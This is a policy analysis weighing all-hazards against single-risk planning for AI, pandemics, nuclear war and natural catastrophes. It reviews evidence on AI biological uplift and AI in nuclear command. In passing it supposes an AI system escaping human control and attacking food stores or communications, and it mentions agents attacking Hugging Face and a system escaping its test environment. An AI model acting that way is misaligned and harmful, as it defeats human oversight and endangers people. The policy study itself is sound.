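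All four rising risks come from human activity or depend heavily on it. Willis and colleagues attribute the changes to new technology, immature international governance, poor human development that destabilises societies, and the hazards' effects on one another.

In the act, Congress asked for expert estimates of the combined risk over the next 30 years, but the report's summary gives none, and one section of the report is called "Why We Do Not Focus on Probabilities". That choice is defensible when published estimates for nuclear war run from negligible to over 80%, but it means Congress cannot use the report to decide how much AI should get compared with pandemics.

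It is also unclear whether this assessment is the department's own. Pielke's *Global Existential Risks* treats it as the department's first under the act, but according to a notice in the report, its findings do not necessarily reflect the department's official opinion. If it does count, it was late, and the next one is not due until December 2033. A ten-year interval is reasonable for supervolcanoes but far too long for AI. The finding that there was little empirical evidence about AI risk dates from two years before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

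Willis and colleagues sort the hazards by how far the damage would reach and how good the evidence is, and they recommend managing them differently. They say governments should write detailed plans where the evidence is adequate, fund research where it is not, and expand international cooperation. An official could plan now for a small asteroid, because its size and path would show roughly which region to evacuate, but nobody could identify such a region for an AI system that escapes control.

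Both sides can find support in these recommendations. The report backs a broad portfolio for assessment, since it treats all six hazards as the government's responsibility and finds that they affect one another. For prevention, it looks much more like an argument for specialists. The measures it lists include safer AI systems, fewer nuclear weapons, lower emissions, safer laboratory experiments and deflecting asteroids, and probably few offices could do even two of these well. The measures begin to overlap only after a disaster, because food, medical supplies and working institutions would help survivors of several of the hazards.

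### Food, power and communications

The case for shared preparation is strongest for food. A nuclear war, a supervolcano or a very large asteroid could each dim the sun enough to ruin harvests, so food reserves and a plan for rationing them would help after any of the three.

Counting natural hazards as well as nuclear war adds some value to a food reserve, but a government that considered only nuclear war would make nearly the same decision about reserves. A supereruption every 15,000 years means a chance of about 0.7% a century. The chance of an asteroid impact that devastates the whole world is about 0.001%, and Ord puts full-scale nuclear war at 5%. If all three would cause equally bad famines, the two natural hazards make a food reserve roughly 13% more valuable than nuclear war alone would. Smaller eruptions, such as Tambora's in 1815, are more frequent and would raise that figure somewhat.

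Pandemics fit the argument for a single policy less well. A virus leaves farms and power stations standing but may keep workers away from them. Moving families into crowded shelters, which is sensible after an earthquake, is dangerous during an outbreak. Tests, vaccines and protective equipment are the most valuable supplies in a pandemic but would do little for people starving after a nuclear war.

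The main objection to all-hazards policy concerns AI. In their list of ways to improve response and recovery, Willis and colleagues mark AI "not applicable", because nobody knows what course an AI catastrophe would take. A more basic problem is that an AI catastrophe might not end. People with enough food can wait out a volcanic eruption or a war and then rebuild, but an AI system that had escaped human control might still be active. If its goals conflicted with human survival, it could attack the food stores and the communications network, so stockpiles and emergency plans would buy a little time at best.

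Someone who regards loss of control as the largest existential risk therefore has good reason to put little money into all-hazards response. But some AI disasters would not involve loss of control. Willis and colleagues also warn that AI could destabilise critical infrastructure. If an AI-run attack shut down the power grid, a hospital with its own generators and paper records could keep treating patients, as it could after a storm or an attack by human hackers. A FEMA strategy that assumed power and communications had failed would suit this situation well. General preparation can limit the damage from AI disasters that leave people in charge, but it is no substitute for preventing loss of control.

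### Assessments and gaps

In *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, Rhodes and Kemp surveyed the international rules on catastrophic risks and found them fragmented and insufficient. Nuclear, chemical and biological warfare, climate change and pandemics all have dedicated rules, though these often work poorly. For catastrophic uses of AI, asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight away from the Earth to cool it), they found more gaps than effective policy. An arms-control ministry or a health agency would have had no reason to look for gaps across all these risks.

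A comprehensive process can still miss things. The American act defines food as a basic need, and several of the catastrophes it covers would kill mainly through famine, but it doesn't name anyone from the Department of Agriculture among the officials to be consulted. The secretary may add other people, so this is easy to fix. In April 2026, the U.S. Code's *Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk* still listed the US Agency for International Development, which the Trump administration had closed the year before.

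The more serious weakness is that finding a gap does not oblige anyone to fill it. Britain has much longer experience of this than the United States. Since 2008 the government has published a National Risk Register, based on a classified assessment of the dangers facing the country. For each danger, officials describe a reasonable worst case and score its likelihood and impact, and a lead department takes responsibility. The 2025 edition covers 89 risks, from local accidents to pandemics.

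Pandemic influenza was at or near the top of the register from the start. In 2016 the government ran Exercise Cygnus, a national rehearsal for a severe flu pandemic, which exposed weaknesses in areas such as social care. Many of these remained when COVID-19 arrived. The public inquiry into COVID-19 concluded in July 2024 that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because its planning had concentrated on influenza. So Britain had an assessment and an exercise, two of the four things the American act requires, and was still badly prepared for a danger it had ranked among the worst.

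The register also measures extreme risks poorly. In the 2023 edition, any event that would kill more than 1,000 people in Britain receives the top score for deaths. The worst pandemic scenario, with up to 840,000 deaths, therefore gets the same score for deaths as a disaster that kills 1,100. Officials also judge likelihood over only two years for attacks and five years for accidents and natural events. These choices suit a county emergency planner, but they obscure the difference between a bad disaster and one that could end civilisation.

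AI fits poorly into this system. The register deals mainly with sudden events, but the government treats AI as a chronic risk, meaning one that builds up gradually, and covers it in a separate analysis. Loss of control over an AI system could happen gradually or within days. Although the country has a well-developed all-hazards system, the government relies for technical advice on the danger on a specialist body, the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models.

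The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has tried to improve the British system from outside. *Future Proof*, its 2021 report by Toby Ord, Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther, recommended that the government appoint a chief risk officer, as large companies do. A House of Lords committee made a similar recommendation that December. The government instead created a head of resilience within the Cabinet Office, with less independence than the committee wanted. The centre probably contributed to this, but after COVID-19 many others were also demanding changes, so it's hard to say how much.

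Britain has gone further than the United States in some ways. It updates its assessment regularly, and in autumn 2025 it held Exercise Pegasus, a large national pandemic exercise. The comparison suggests that an all-hazards law needs deadlines and a named official for each danger at least as much as it needs a good assessment. Global Shield can't take credit for the American act, because it launched after Congress passed it. But a group that wants all-hazards policy could usefully press FEMA to finish the strategy, which few single-risk groups would make their first request.

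### Spreading effort when the estimates are uncertain

A government that wants to make a catastrophe as unlikely as possible should put each extra dollar wherever it is expected to remove the most risk. Being unsure of the estimates does not by itself change where that is. Spreading spending across catastrophes is therefore different from spreading savings across investments, which people do because they don't know which will do well and want to avoid ruin if one company fails.

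Suppose a government thinks the existential risk from AI is equally likely to be 10% or 1%, and is sure that the risk from nuclear war is 1%. Its average estimate for AI is 5.5%. If a million dollars always removed the same fraction of either risk, every dollar should go to AI, however unsure the government was.

Spreading money across several dangers makes sense when each extra dollar spent on one achieves less than the last, but the shares can still be very unequal. Suppose that quadrupling the money spent on a danger only doubles the reduction in risk. The best division then gives each danger a share proportional to the square of its risk, or about 97% for AI and 3% for nuclear war. With Shulman and Thornley's risk estimates of 10% for AI and 5% for nuclear war, the division is 80% to 20%. Different assumptions about how returns diminish would give different shares.

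Uncertainty gives governments another reason to keep some expertise in every field. If new evidence showed that engineered pandemics were ten times more dangerous than previously thought, a country could find money to prepare for them within months, but it could not train virologists that quickly. Willis and colleagues likewise recommend research to reduce the uncertainty, and adaptable plans for cases where it can't be reduced.

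A donor who gives $1 million to a field that already receives $100 million hardly changes what the next dollar there can achieve, so the donor may do best to give the whole sum to the most promising field.

### Legislators who doubt one of the risks

A senator who thinks human extinction from AI is science fiction can still support a bill about pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids. The best example is the 2022 act, which had two sponsors from each party and became law six months after Portman introduced it. Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence in Britain and the AI Kill Switch Act in the United States have not come close to becoming law.

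But that success is weaker evidence than it looks. Very few members of Congress had to take a position on the act itself, because it was part of the defence authorisation bill. The House passed the whole bill by 350 votes to 80 and the Senate by 83 to 11, but those were votes on an $858 billion military budget. The act also requires much less than the AI bills do: an assessment, a strategy and an exercise, with no new office and no limits on any industry. A company that would spend millions to defeat a ban on its main product had no reason to oppose it.

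A long list of risks can also attract opponents. A legislator who dislikes climate policy, for example, may distrust a bill that covers both climate change and nuclear war. Supporters of the pandemic preparedness act faced a similar problem when many Republicans came to associate preparedness with lockdowns.

The Future of Life Institute has published open letters about a single danger and about several. Its 2023 letter asking for a pause in AI training collected more than 30,000 signatures. Its 2024 *Open letter calling on world leaders to show long-view leadership*, published with The Elders, a group of former presidents, prime ministers and other public figures, covers the climate crisis, pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI, and has 2,672 signatures. The comparison doesn't support the idea that a list of dangers attracts more people than one danger does. However, the subject doesn't explain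 the whole difference, because the pause letter came out two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, amid intense public interest in AI, and had Elon Musk's support. Neither letter shows what legislators would do.

Broad agendas may be better at bringing officials together than at rousing the public. According to Founders Pledge, members of Congress took part in Global Shield's 2024 summit. Such meetings can keep a low-profile law from being neglected, if somebody asks the members to follow up. Since the summit, the government has published RAND's assessment but apparently none of the other work the act requires.

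### The Elders' proposal

In 2026 The Elders narrowed their message to AI while drawing on experience with the other dangers. In March they joined Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and other experts in urging governments to regulate AI companies. The Elders' call to action, *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good*, prioritizes military uses of AI, human rights and environmental damage. It does not list extinction as a priority, although the signatories warn that the "biological, chemical and nuclear risks could be catastrophic".

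In September, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) pointed to nuclear weapons and infectious diseases, in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, as global risks that governments have already learned to govern. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü led the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. Four days later, The Elders published principles for political leaders that name nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and the ozone layer as precedents. The Elders want the United States and China to begin negotiating common safety standards for AI. Their *Artificial Intelligence* adds the longer-term aim of a global body that sets norms.

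Some precedents are more useful for AI than others. Nuclear inspectors can count uranium and plutonium because these are scarce and hard to make. Inspectors could also count advanced chips and large data centres, but anyone who obtains a finished AI model can copy it. The chemical weapons treaty may be a closer match, because its inspectors have to visit ordinary factories that could make either fertiliser or poison, though Syria used chemical weapons after joining it.

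The 1987 ozone agreement depended on a small number of manufacturers. AI is similarly concentrated today, and the Elders complain that a few companies in two countries control the technology. But the chemical manufacturers could sell substitutes for the products they gave up, while an AI company that agreed not to build superintelligence might have nothing as profitable to sell instead.

The rules on infectious disease are a more modest model for AI policy and would be easier to apply. Under the International Health Regulations, a country that judges an outbreak to be a possible international emergency must notify WHO within 24 hours. An equivalent rule for AI could require a developer to tell its government, and governments to tell one another, when a system escapes its test environment. In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience proposed a system for reporting AI incidents in Britain.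 WHO cannot punish a country that reports late, and an AI rule based on the health regulations would have the same weakness.

Governments adopted most of these agreements after the harm was plain to see. They signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty 23 years after Hiroshima, and the Montreal Protocol two years after scientists announced the ozone hole. People who fear an irreversible loss of control over AI think the rules have to be in place before that happens, so none of these agreements is a full model for the worst case.

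The Elders use other dangers as a guide to an agreement that covers only AI, and they are not asking for all-hazards policy. A group that lobbies only on AI could borrow the same lessons without working on pandemics or nuclear war.

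## How AI changes pandemic and nuclear risk

The Elders look to agreements on nuclear weapons and infectious disease for lessons about AI. AI may also change the dangers those agreements address. A chatbot could help someone make a pathogen, and a faulty AI system could give a general a false warning of a missile attack. If so, some of the risk from pandemics and nuclear war is also risk from AI, and a government can't neatly budget for each danger separately.

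### The Converging Risks project

The Federation of American Scientists examined this overlap in a joint project with the Future of Life Institute, whose campaigns are now mainly about AI. They held six roundtables on nuclear command, biology, cybersecurity, military uses of AI, artificial general intelligence, and how these risks interact. More than 300 people from government, AI companies, universities and non-profits took part. After 18 months, the Federation's *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) reported the main conclusion that AI changes "the speed, scale, complexity, and interaction of risks that already exist."

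In May 2026, the Federation of American Scientists released the project's two main publications, a short briefing book for policymakers called *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* and a full report called *Converging Risks*. The Future of Life Institute paid for the work, though the views are those of the federation's staff.

Both use a formula common in national security, in which risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence. Threat covers who might cause harm and what they can do, vulnerability covers the weaknesses that let them succeed, and consequence is the damage. AI could raise all three at once, for example by helping an attacker, by adding software that nobody fully understands to a warning system, and by leaving less time to respond. If each rose by 20%, the product would rise by 73%. The federation warns against taking the formula literally, because attackers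 adapt to defences and the factors affect one another.

Many of the recommendations apply to AI in general, such as giving the government its own capacity to test models and creating a national system for reporting AI incidents. The table shows the main recommendations for biology and nuclear weapons.

| Aim | Biology | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent a disaster | Screen DNA orders, make laboratories safer, test AI models against realistic threats, give defenders early access to risky capabilities | Keep meaningful human control, review AI independently before using it near nuclear systems, rehearse crises in war games |
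| Limit the damage | Disease surveillance, faster development of drugs and vaccines, outbreak response | Crisis communication, plans to contain escalation, confidence-building with allies and rivals |

A public-health organisation could support almost everything in the biology column. The Federation of American Scientists notes that screening, surveillance and outbreak response "matter even if the most extreme AI-bio risks do not materialize."

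The coverage of nuclear weapons is much narrower. The full report cites New START as an example of how a treaty can limit the consequences of a war, but it doesn't recommend a replacement or any new limit on warheads. The briefing book has no recommendation specific to nuclear weapons. This project was about AI, and the federation still follows the subject through a separate team that tracks the world's nuclear arsenals. But a legislator who read only the briefing book would not learn that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, had expired three months earlier.

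### Evidence on AI and biological attacks

AI could let more people make pathogens that only experts can make now, and it could let experts make pathogens worse than any in nature. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* warns that, without better safeguards, someone might be able to use AI to design a pathogen of the second kind within the next few years. But most public studies so far have measured how much AI helps novices.

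Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, help novices a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use LLMs with novices who had only the internet. Across eight sets of tasks, those with LLMs were about four times as accurate. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that experts had attempted. The LLMs often did better alone than novices did with their help, so the novices were not getting as much out of them as they could.

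The benefit was much harder to find in a laboratory. Active Site, a non-profit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks of the kind needed to reconstruct a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes this as the largest public randomised trial of its kind. All participants had materials, minimal instructions and internet access, and about half also had LLMs, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. Of those with LLMs, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

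With groups of about 76 people, that is four successes against five. The trial therefore gives no sign that LLMs turned novices into capable virologists, but it can't rule out a modest benefit. When the researchers pooled the results for all the tasks, they estimated that LLMs made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The models in that trial date from mid-2025, and more recent evaluations of AI in biology are less reassuring. In Anthropic's 2026 tests of its Claude Mythos Preview model, biologists with PhDs scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI help on a planning exercise about a catastrophic biological scenario, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. No plan was fully workable. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that leading models were better than PhD-level scientists at troubleshooting laboratory work.

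*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, warns that AI agents may increasingly run several specialised biology programs together, for tasks ranging from planning an experiment to automating the laboratory work. This could matter a good deal for novices, who struggled in the trial partly because they had to do the laboratory work themselves.

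Anthropic and OpenAI both strengthened their biological safeguards in 2025 as a precaution, because they could no longer rule out that their models would give novices meaningful help. The largest gap in the evidence is how much AI helps people who already have laboratory skills. They need less help than novices to become dangerous, and nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial on this question.

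### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

Before these trials, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters how AI might change the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert put the chance at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments.

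Most participants expected that AI would not do that until after 2030. But when the institute checked with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

Later forecasts don't support the conclusion that the risk is now 1.5% a year. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a second survey, of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists, which the institute ran after o3 had passed the test. Their median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the question also counted outbreaks that cost at least $1 trillion. The new forecast did not show the fivefold increase that experts had predicted, although the two panels contained different people and some of the second may not have known about o3.

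The second panel had expected LLMs to be far more useful in Active Site's laboratory than they were. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with LLMs would succeed, five times the actual share, and the virologists were furthest off, at 40%. When Parry and colleagues told the participants the results, their median forecast of the risk of a large outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They would raise it to 0.7% if a new trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with LLMs and 5% without them.

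Experts in the first survey also considered a separate scenario in which AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% in that scenario, but at 0.4% if two kinds of safeguard were in place. AI companies would have to keep their most capable models private and stop users from tricking the models into giving forbidden help, and major economies would have to make DNA suppliers screen their customers and orders. By these estimates, the safeguards would remove nearly nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added.

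That forecast is encouraging, but it is based on stricter safeguards than the ones that exist. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), the developer can't take them back, and users can remove the safety training. American screening rules don't yet cover privately funded buyers. The forecasts also cover epidemics far too small to count as global catastrophes, so they give little guidance on how likely AI is to help someone cause human extinction.

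### AI in nuclear command and early warning

The Federation of American Scientists thinks AI is unlikely to let terrorists build an advanced nuclear weapon soon. The greater nuclear worry is that AI will make war between nuclear-armed states more likely, most directly through the systems that warn of an attack and carry launch orders.

In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have used far more. An AI system might produce fewer false alarms than the Soviet one did, but an officer might find it harder to question, because the officer may not be able to trace how it reached its conclusion and people tend to defer to output that sounds confident. Unusual data or tampering could also cause the system to report an attack that isn't happening.

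AI could also leave leaders less time to decide. If the other side moves faster too, leaders may feel they have to act at once, even though faster analysis should in principle give them longer to think. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) warns that commanders may rely on an AI recommendation instead of waiting for a detailed analysis, and identifies the use of AI in nuclear command as the most serious long-term danger from military AI.

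No government has reported a nuclear crisis caused by AI, so the evidence for this danger is indirect and comes from past false alarms and research on how people use automated systems. The federation accepts that existing safeguards remain robust in many settings. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) acknowledges that AI might sometimes judge better than a frightened leader. It also cites an argument that an AI system built to assume that opponents act rationally could have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

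Several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would maintain human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use them. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia did not join either statement. American law also makes human control national policy.

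The American and Chinese statement is narrower than the one from 2022 because it covers the decision but not the information behind it. A president who orders a launch after a false warning from an AI system has still made a human decision. The federation makes a similar point about officials who have formal authority over an AI system but lack the time, information or training to overrule it. It wants governments to check that these officials could overrule the system in practice.

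Other countries can't easily verify any of these promises, because inspectors can't see what software a command centre runs. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep them. The Soviet Union built a system, known as the "dead hand", to help launch a retaliatory strike if an attack killed its leaders. A weaker country that feared such an attack might want something similar. The promises offer only modest protection, but they are still worth having because officials and legislators can hold their own militaries to them.

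### AI that could find hidden weapons

Countries hide some of their nuclear weapons in submarines or move them around on trucks so that they can strike back after an attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that advanced AI could locate submarines and mobile launchers, or make missile defences good enough to stop retaliation. A country that believed its weapons were exposed might launch them early in a crisis for fear of losing them.

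No one has demonstrated that AI could enable an attacker to destroy all of a country's nuclear weapons in a first strike, and it would be very hard to do. Suppose a country has ten mobile launchers and an attacker has an independent 90% chance of destroying each one. The attacker then has only a 35% chance of destroying all ten. Even at 99% per launcher, there is about a 10% chance that at least one survives, and one could be enough to destroy a city. The chances might not be independent, because a single breakthrough in tracking could expose every launcher at once. But the defender can also use countermeasures such as decoys. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that these could defeat even a superintelligent AI.

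Fearon may well be right about what AI could do, but leaders might act on their fears about it, so the danger could arise well before the technology works, or even if it never does. Leaders also can't count a rival's AI capabilities as they can count its bombers, so two governments could reach very different conclusions about who is ahead.

Promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons don't protect against this danger, because people would be the ones deciding to strike first. Traditional arms control is more relevant. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences, partly so that each could remain confident in its ability to retaliate. The United States left that treaty in 2002. Limits on warheads also help, because they leave an attacker with fewer to aim at hidden forces. So even someone who worries about nuclear war only because of AI has a reason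 to care about arms control treaties that don't mention AI.

### A race for advanced AI

A race for advanced AI could also bring two countries close to war. A government might act first if it believed its rival was about to gain a permanent military advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments to threaten sabotage, from hacking a rival's AI project to bombing its data centres. They compare this to mutual assured destruction and call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They think it could be stable, because no country would try to dominate the others if it expected them to sabotage the attempt. To keep it stable, they recommend clear warnings about what would provoke a response, data centres far from cities, and enough openness for rivals to see what happens inside those data centres.

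The historical evidence on preventive attacks is mixed. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. These cases suggest that governments take such threats seriously but are much more cautious when the target could start a nuclear war. It is uncertain whether they would stay cautious if they thought their country's survival was at stake.

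The evidence that some Americans see AI as a race is stronger. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, and Donald Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But Rendall and colleagues don't think China is yet committed to racing to superintelligence. They add that spying might make any lead short-lived, which would weaken the case for attacking. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that if leaders expect gradual progress that others can copy, AI may remain a matter of ordinary economic and military competition.

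Slowing the AI race between the United States and China would reduce the danger of nuclear war as well as the danger of losing control of AI. The two countries could slow it by agreeing on common safety standards, as The Elders want. A hotline between them would be useful in a crisis that began over a data centre, a satellite or an island. Some AI policies would therefore also reduce nuclear risk, but they don't replace limits on nuclear weapons.

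### AI as a defence

AI can also strengthen defences against all these dangers. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) added AI to its list of technology priorities after a public meeting in June 2026. The commission wants the United States to use AI to detect outbreaks, diagnose disease, develop drugs and vaccines, and trace the origins of pathogens. It also wants DNA screening that adapts as threats change, since AI may defeat current systems.

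It is hard to ensure that defenders benefit first. The Federation of American Scientists suggests releasing low-risk AI capabilities widely, controlling access to riskier ones, and giving the most dangerous only to trusted defenders. Software companies could then fix weaknesses, and DNA suppliers could update their screening, before attackers had the same tools. But restrictions also delay useful research, and somebody has to decide who counts as trusted. The federation therefore recommends regularly reviewing whether each restriction should continue.

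Defence against pandemics also depends on things AI can't supply quickly. Scientists designed one of the main COVID-19 vaccines within about two days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020. Trials and manufacturing then took most of a year. If AI had cut the design time to two minutes, Americans would have received the vaccine about two days earlier. AI may speed up trials and factory work too, but a country still needs the factories. A paper on AI and biotechnology from Harvard's Belfer Center therefore recommends that governments help pay for vaccine manufacturing capacity.

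In nuclear policy, AI might help filter out false alarms. It might also help monitor arms-control agreements, for example by searching satellite images for undeclared launchers, though this is useful only if such agreements exist.

### Measures that serve both agendas

DNA screening is the clearest example of a measure that people should support whether they worry mainly about AI or pandemics. It can stop attackers who learned from an AI system as well as those who learned at a university. This helps explain why the heads of AI companies and biosecurity specialists have campaigned for the same law. An advocacy group that works only on AI can lobby for screening without hiring a pandemic team.

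Other measures score poorly if an organisation counts pandemics and nuclear war only when AI contributes to them. Suppose that natural pandemics as bad as COVID-19 begin in 1% of years, roughly the historical rate, and that people cause large epidemics without AI in another 0.3%. In the experts' scenario without safeguards, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the annual risk. A vaccine factory could help with all of these outbreaks, but screening does nothing about natural ones. The table shows how much of each measure's value comes from outbreaks involving AI, assuming every outbreak is equally harmful.

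| Measure | If AI adds 0.95 points | If AI adds 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | 76% | 25% |
| Vaccine factories | 42% | 7% |

A factory whose benefits are twice its costs is a good investment for a government. An analyst who counted only AI-related outbreaks would reject it, because those benefits would be at most 84% of the costs. Screening with the same overall ratio of benefits to costs would easily pass this AI-only test if AI adds a great deal of risk. If AI adds little, as the laboratory trial suggests was true in mid-2025, even the case for screening rests mostly on risks unrelated to AI.

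The percentages are only illustrative. COVID-19 killed far more than 100,000 people, so natural pandemics may deserve more weight than they get here. But an engineered pathogen could be much worse than COVID-19, which would be a reason to give natural pandemics less weight. Whatever the right percentages are, anyone who counts only one cause will undervalue a measure that protects against many.

A treaty that limits warheads makes a war less destructive whether it starts with an AI error, a human error or an invasion, and inspections reduce the suspicion that makes all of these more dangerous. Promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons deal only with AI, and are easier for a government to make. Leaders might agree on human control, as Biden and Xi did, and present it as progress on nuclear weapons while leaving their arsenals unlimited.

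A focus on AI doesn't have to lead to this result. The Belfer Center paper starts with AI and still ends up discussing vaccine factories. NTI briefs Congress on AI in nuclear weapons systems, as well as on nuclear testing and the end of New START. Both treat AI as one cause among several. The risk is greater for an organisation or donor that has decided in advance to work only on AI, and takes up pandemics and nuclear war only where they overlap with it.

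If a donor moves a grant from treaty verification to work on AI in nuclear command, total nuclear funding may stay the same while an important part of the field loses support. A government should add up a measure's benefits across every cause before deciding whether to pay for it.

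## Public attention, donors and whom the advocates speak for

When a donor moves a grant from treaty verification to AI, treaty verification loses that money. Public concern may work differently, since someone who starts to worry about AI might worry less about nuclear war or might keep worrying about both. If people can worry about only a limited number of risks, a successful campaign on AI would weaken public support for pandemic and nuclear policy, even if nobody in the campaign wanted that.

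### Worry and attention during COVID-19

The psychologist Elke Weber proposed in 1997 that people have a "finite pool of worry", so concern about the environment falls when other worries grow. The idea seemed to fit the 2008 recession, when economic worries displaced some concern about climate change. COVID-19 was a better test, because a frightening new danger arrived within weeks and had little to do with the climate.

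In *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. Concern about climate change had barely changed. Three of the four measures of its seriousness showed no significant change, and the fourth, seriousness for the respondent's own family, fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. In June 2020, 55% thought climate change was the bigger threat to the world's future, and 33% chose COVID-19.

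But people talked about climate change much less. Evensen and colleagues also examined about 124 million British tweets. The share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020, a drop of 56%. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022) found in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* that American Facebook users shared 80% less content about climate change as the disease spread in spring 2020. Sharing recovered briefly that autumn, during record wildfires and droughts.

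Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2020), in *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, found the same difference during the pandemic, when attention to both climate change and terrorism fell but worry about them did not. Weber, who proposed the original hypothesis, was one of the researchers who produced this evidence against it.

These results may not apply to less familiar dangers. Evensen and colleagues suggest that by 2020 climate change had become a permanent worry for many British people. Few people have worried for that long about losing control of AI or about mail-order DNA, so those concerns may be easier to displace. The review *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* calls the evidence on the hypothesis mixed and cites research in which worry about climate change fell during armed conflicts.

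Attention may matter more for policy than worry does. A person can tell a pollster that ten dangers are all very serious, but a congressional committee with time for twenty hearings a year has to leave some topics out. A campaign on AI could therefore crowd out a hearing on vaccines even if voters remain just as worried about pandemics.

There is little sign that attention to AI caused the main setbacks in pandemic and nuclear policy. The $30 billion pandemic plan had failed, and the MacArthur Foundation had decided to stop funding nuclear work, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. New START expired at the end of its fixed term in 2026, and the White House turned down a Russian offer to keep observing its limits because it wanted arms control to include China. AI may still have taken up hearings and staff time that would have gone to the other dangers, but nobody appears to have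 measured this. Crowding out is easiest to see in an organisation with a fixed staff, such as 80,000 Hours, which accepted that focusing on AI would leave other fields more neglected.

### Extinction warnings and AI's present harms

Researchers have tested for crowding out more directly within AI policy. In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday and discuss the risks AI already posed. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether doomsday warnings distract people from those present risks. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States.

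One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about AI's immediate harms, a third about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings, compared with the control group.

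| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

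The extinction headlines made people more concerned about extinction, as expected. The only sign of distraction was the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment. It narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. Participants still thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whatever they had read.

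These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about deepfakes or biased software. They are much weaker evidence about pandemics and nuclear war. A headline about AI killing everyone reminds readers that AI can be dangerous in other ways, which may be why concern about immediate harms rose in the first experiment, but it does not remind them of pandemics. The published results cover only opinions about AI, so they cannot show whether concern about other dangers fell.

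The experiments also measured opinions right after people read five headlines, whereas a campaign may last for years. Participants could rate every harm highly because they did not have to divide a budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people humanise chatbots, accepts that the results are evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but notes that they do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

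### How the public ranks the dangers

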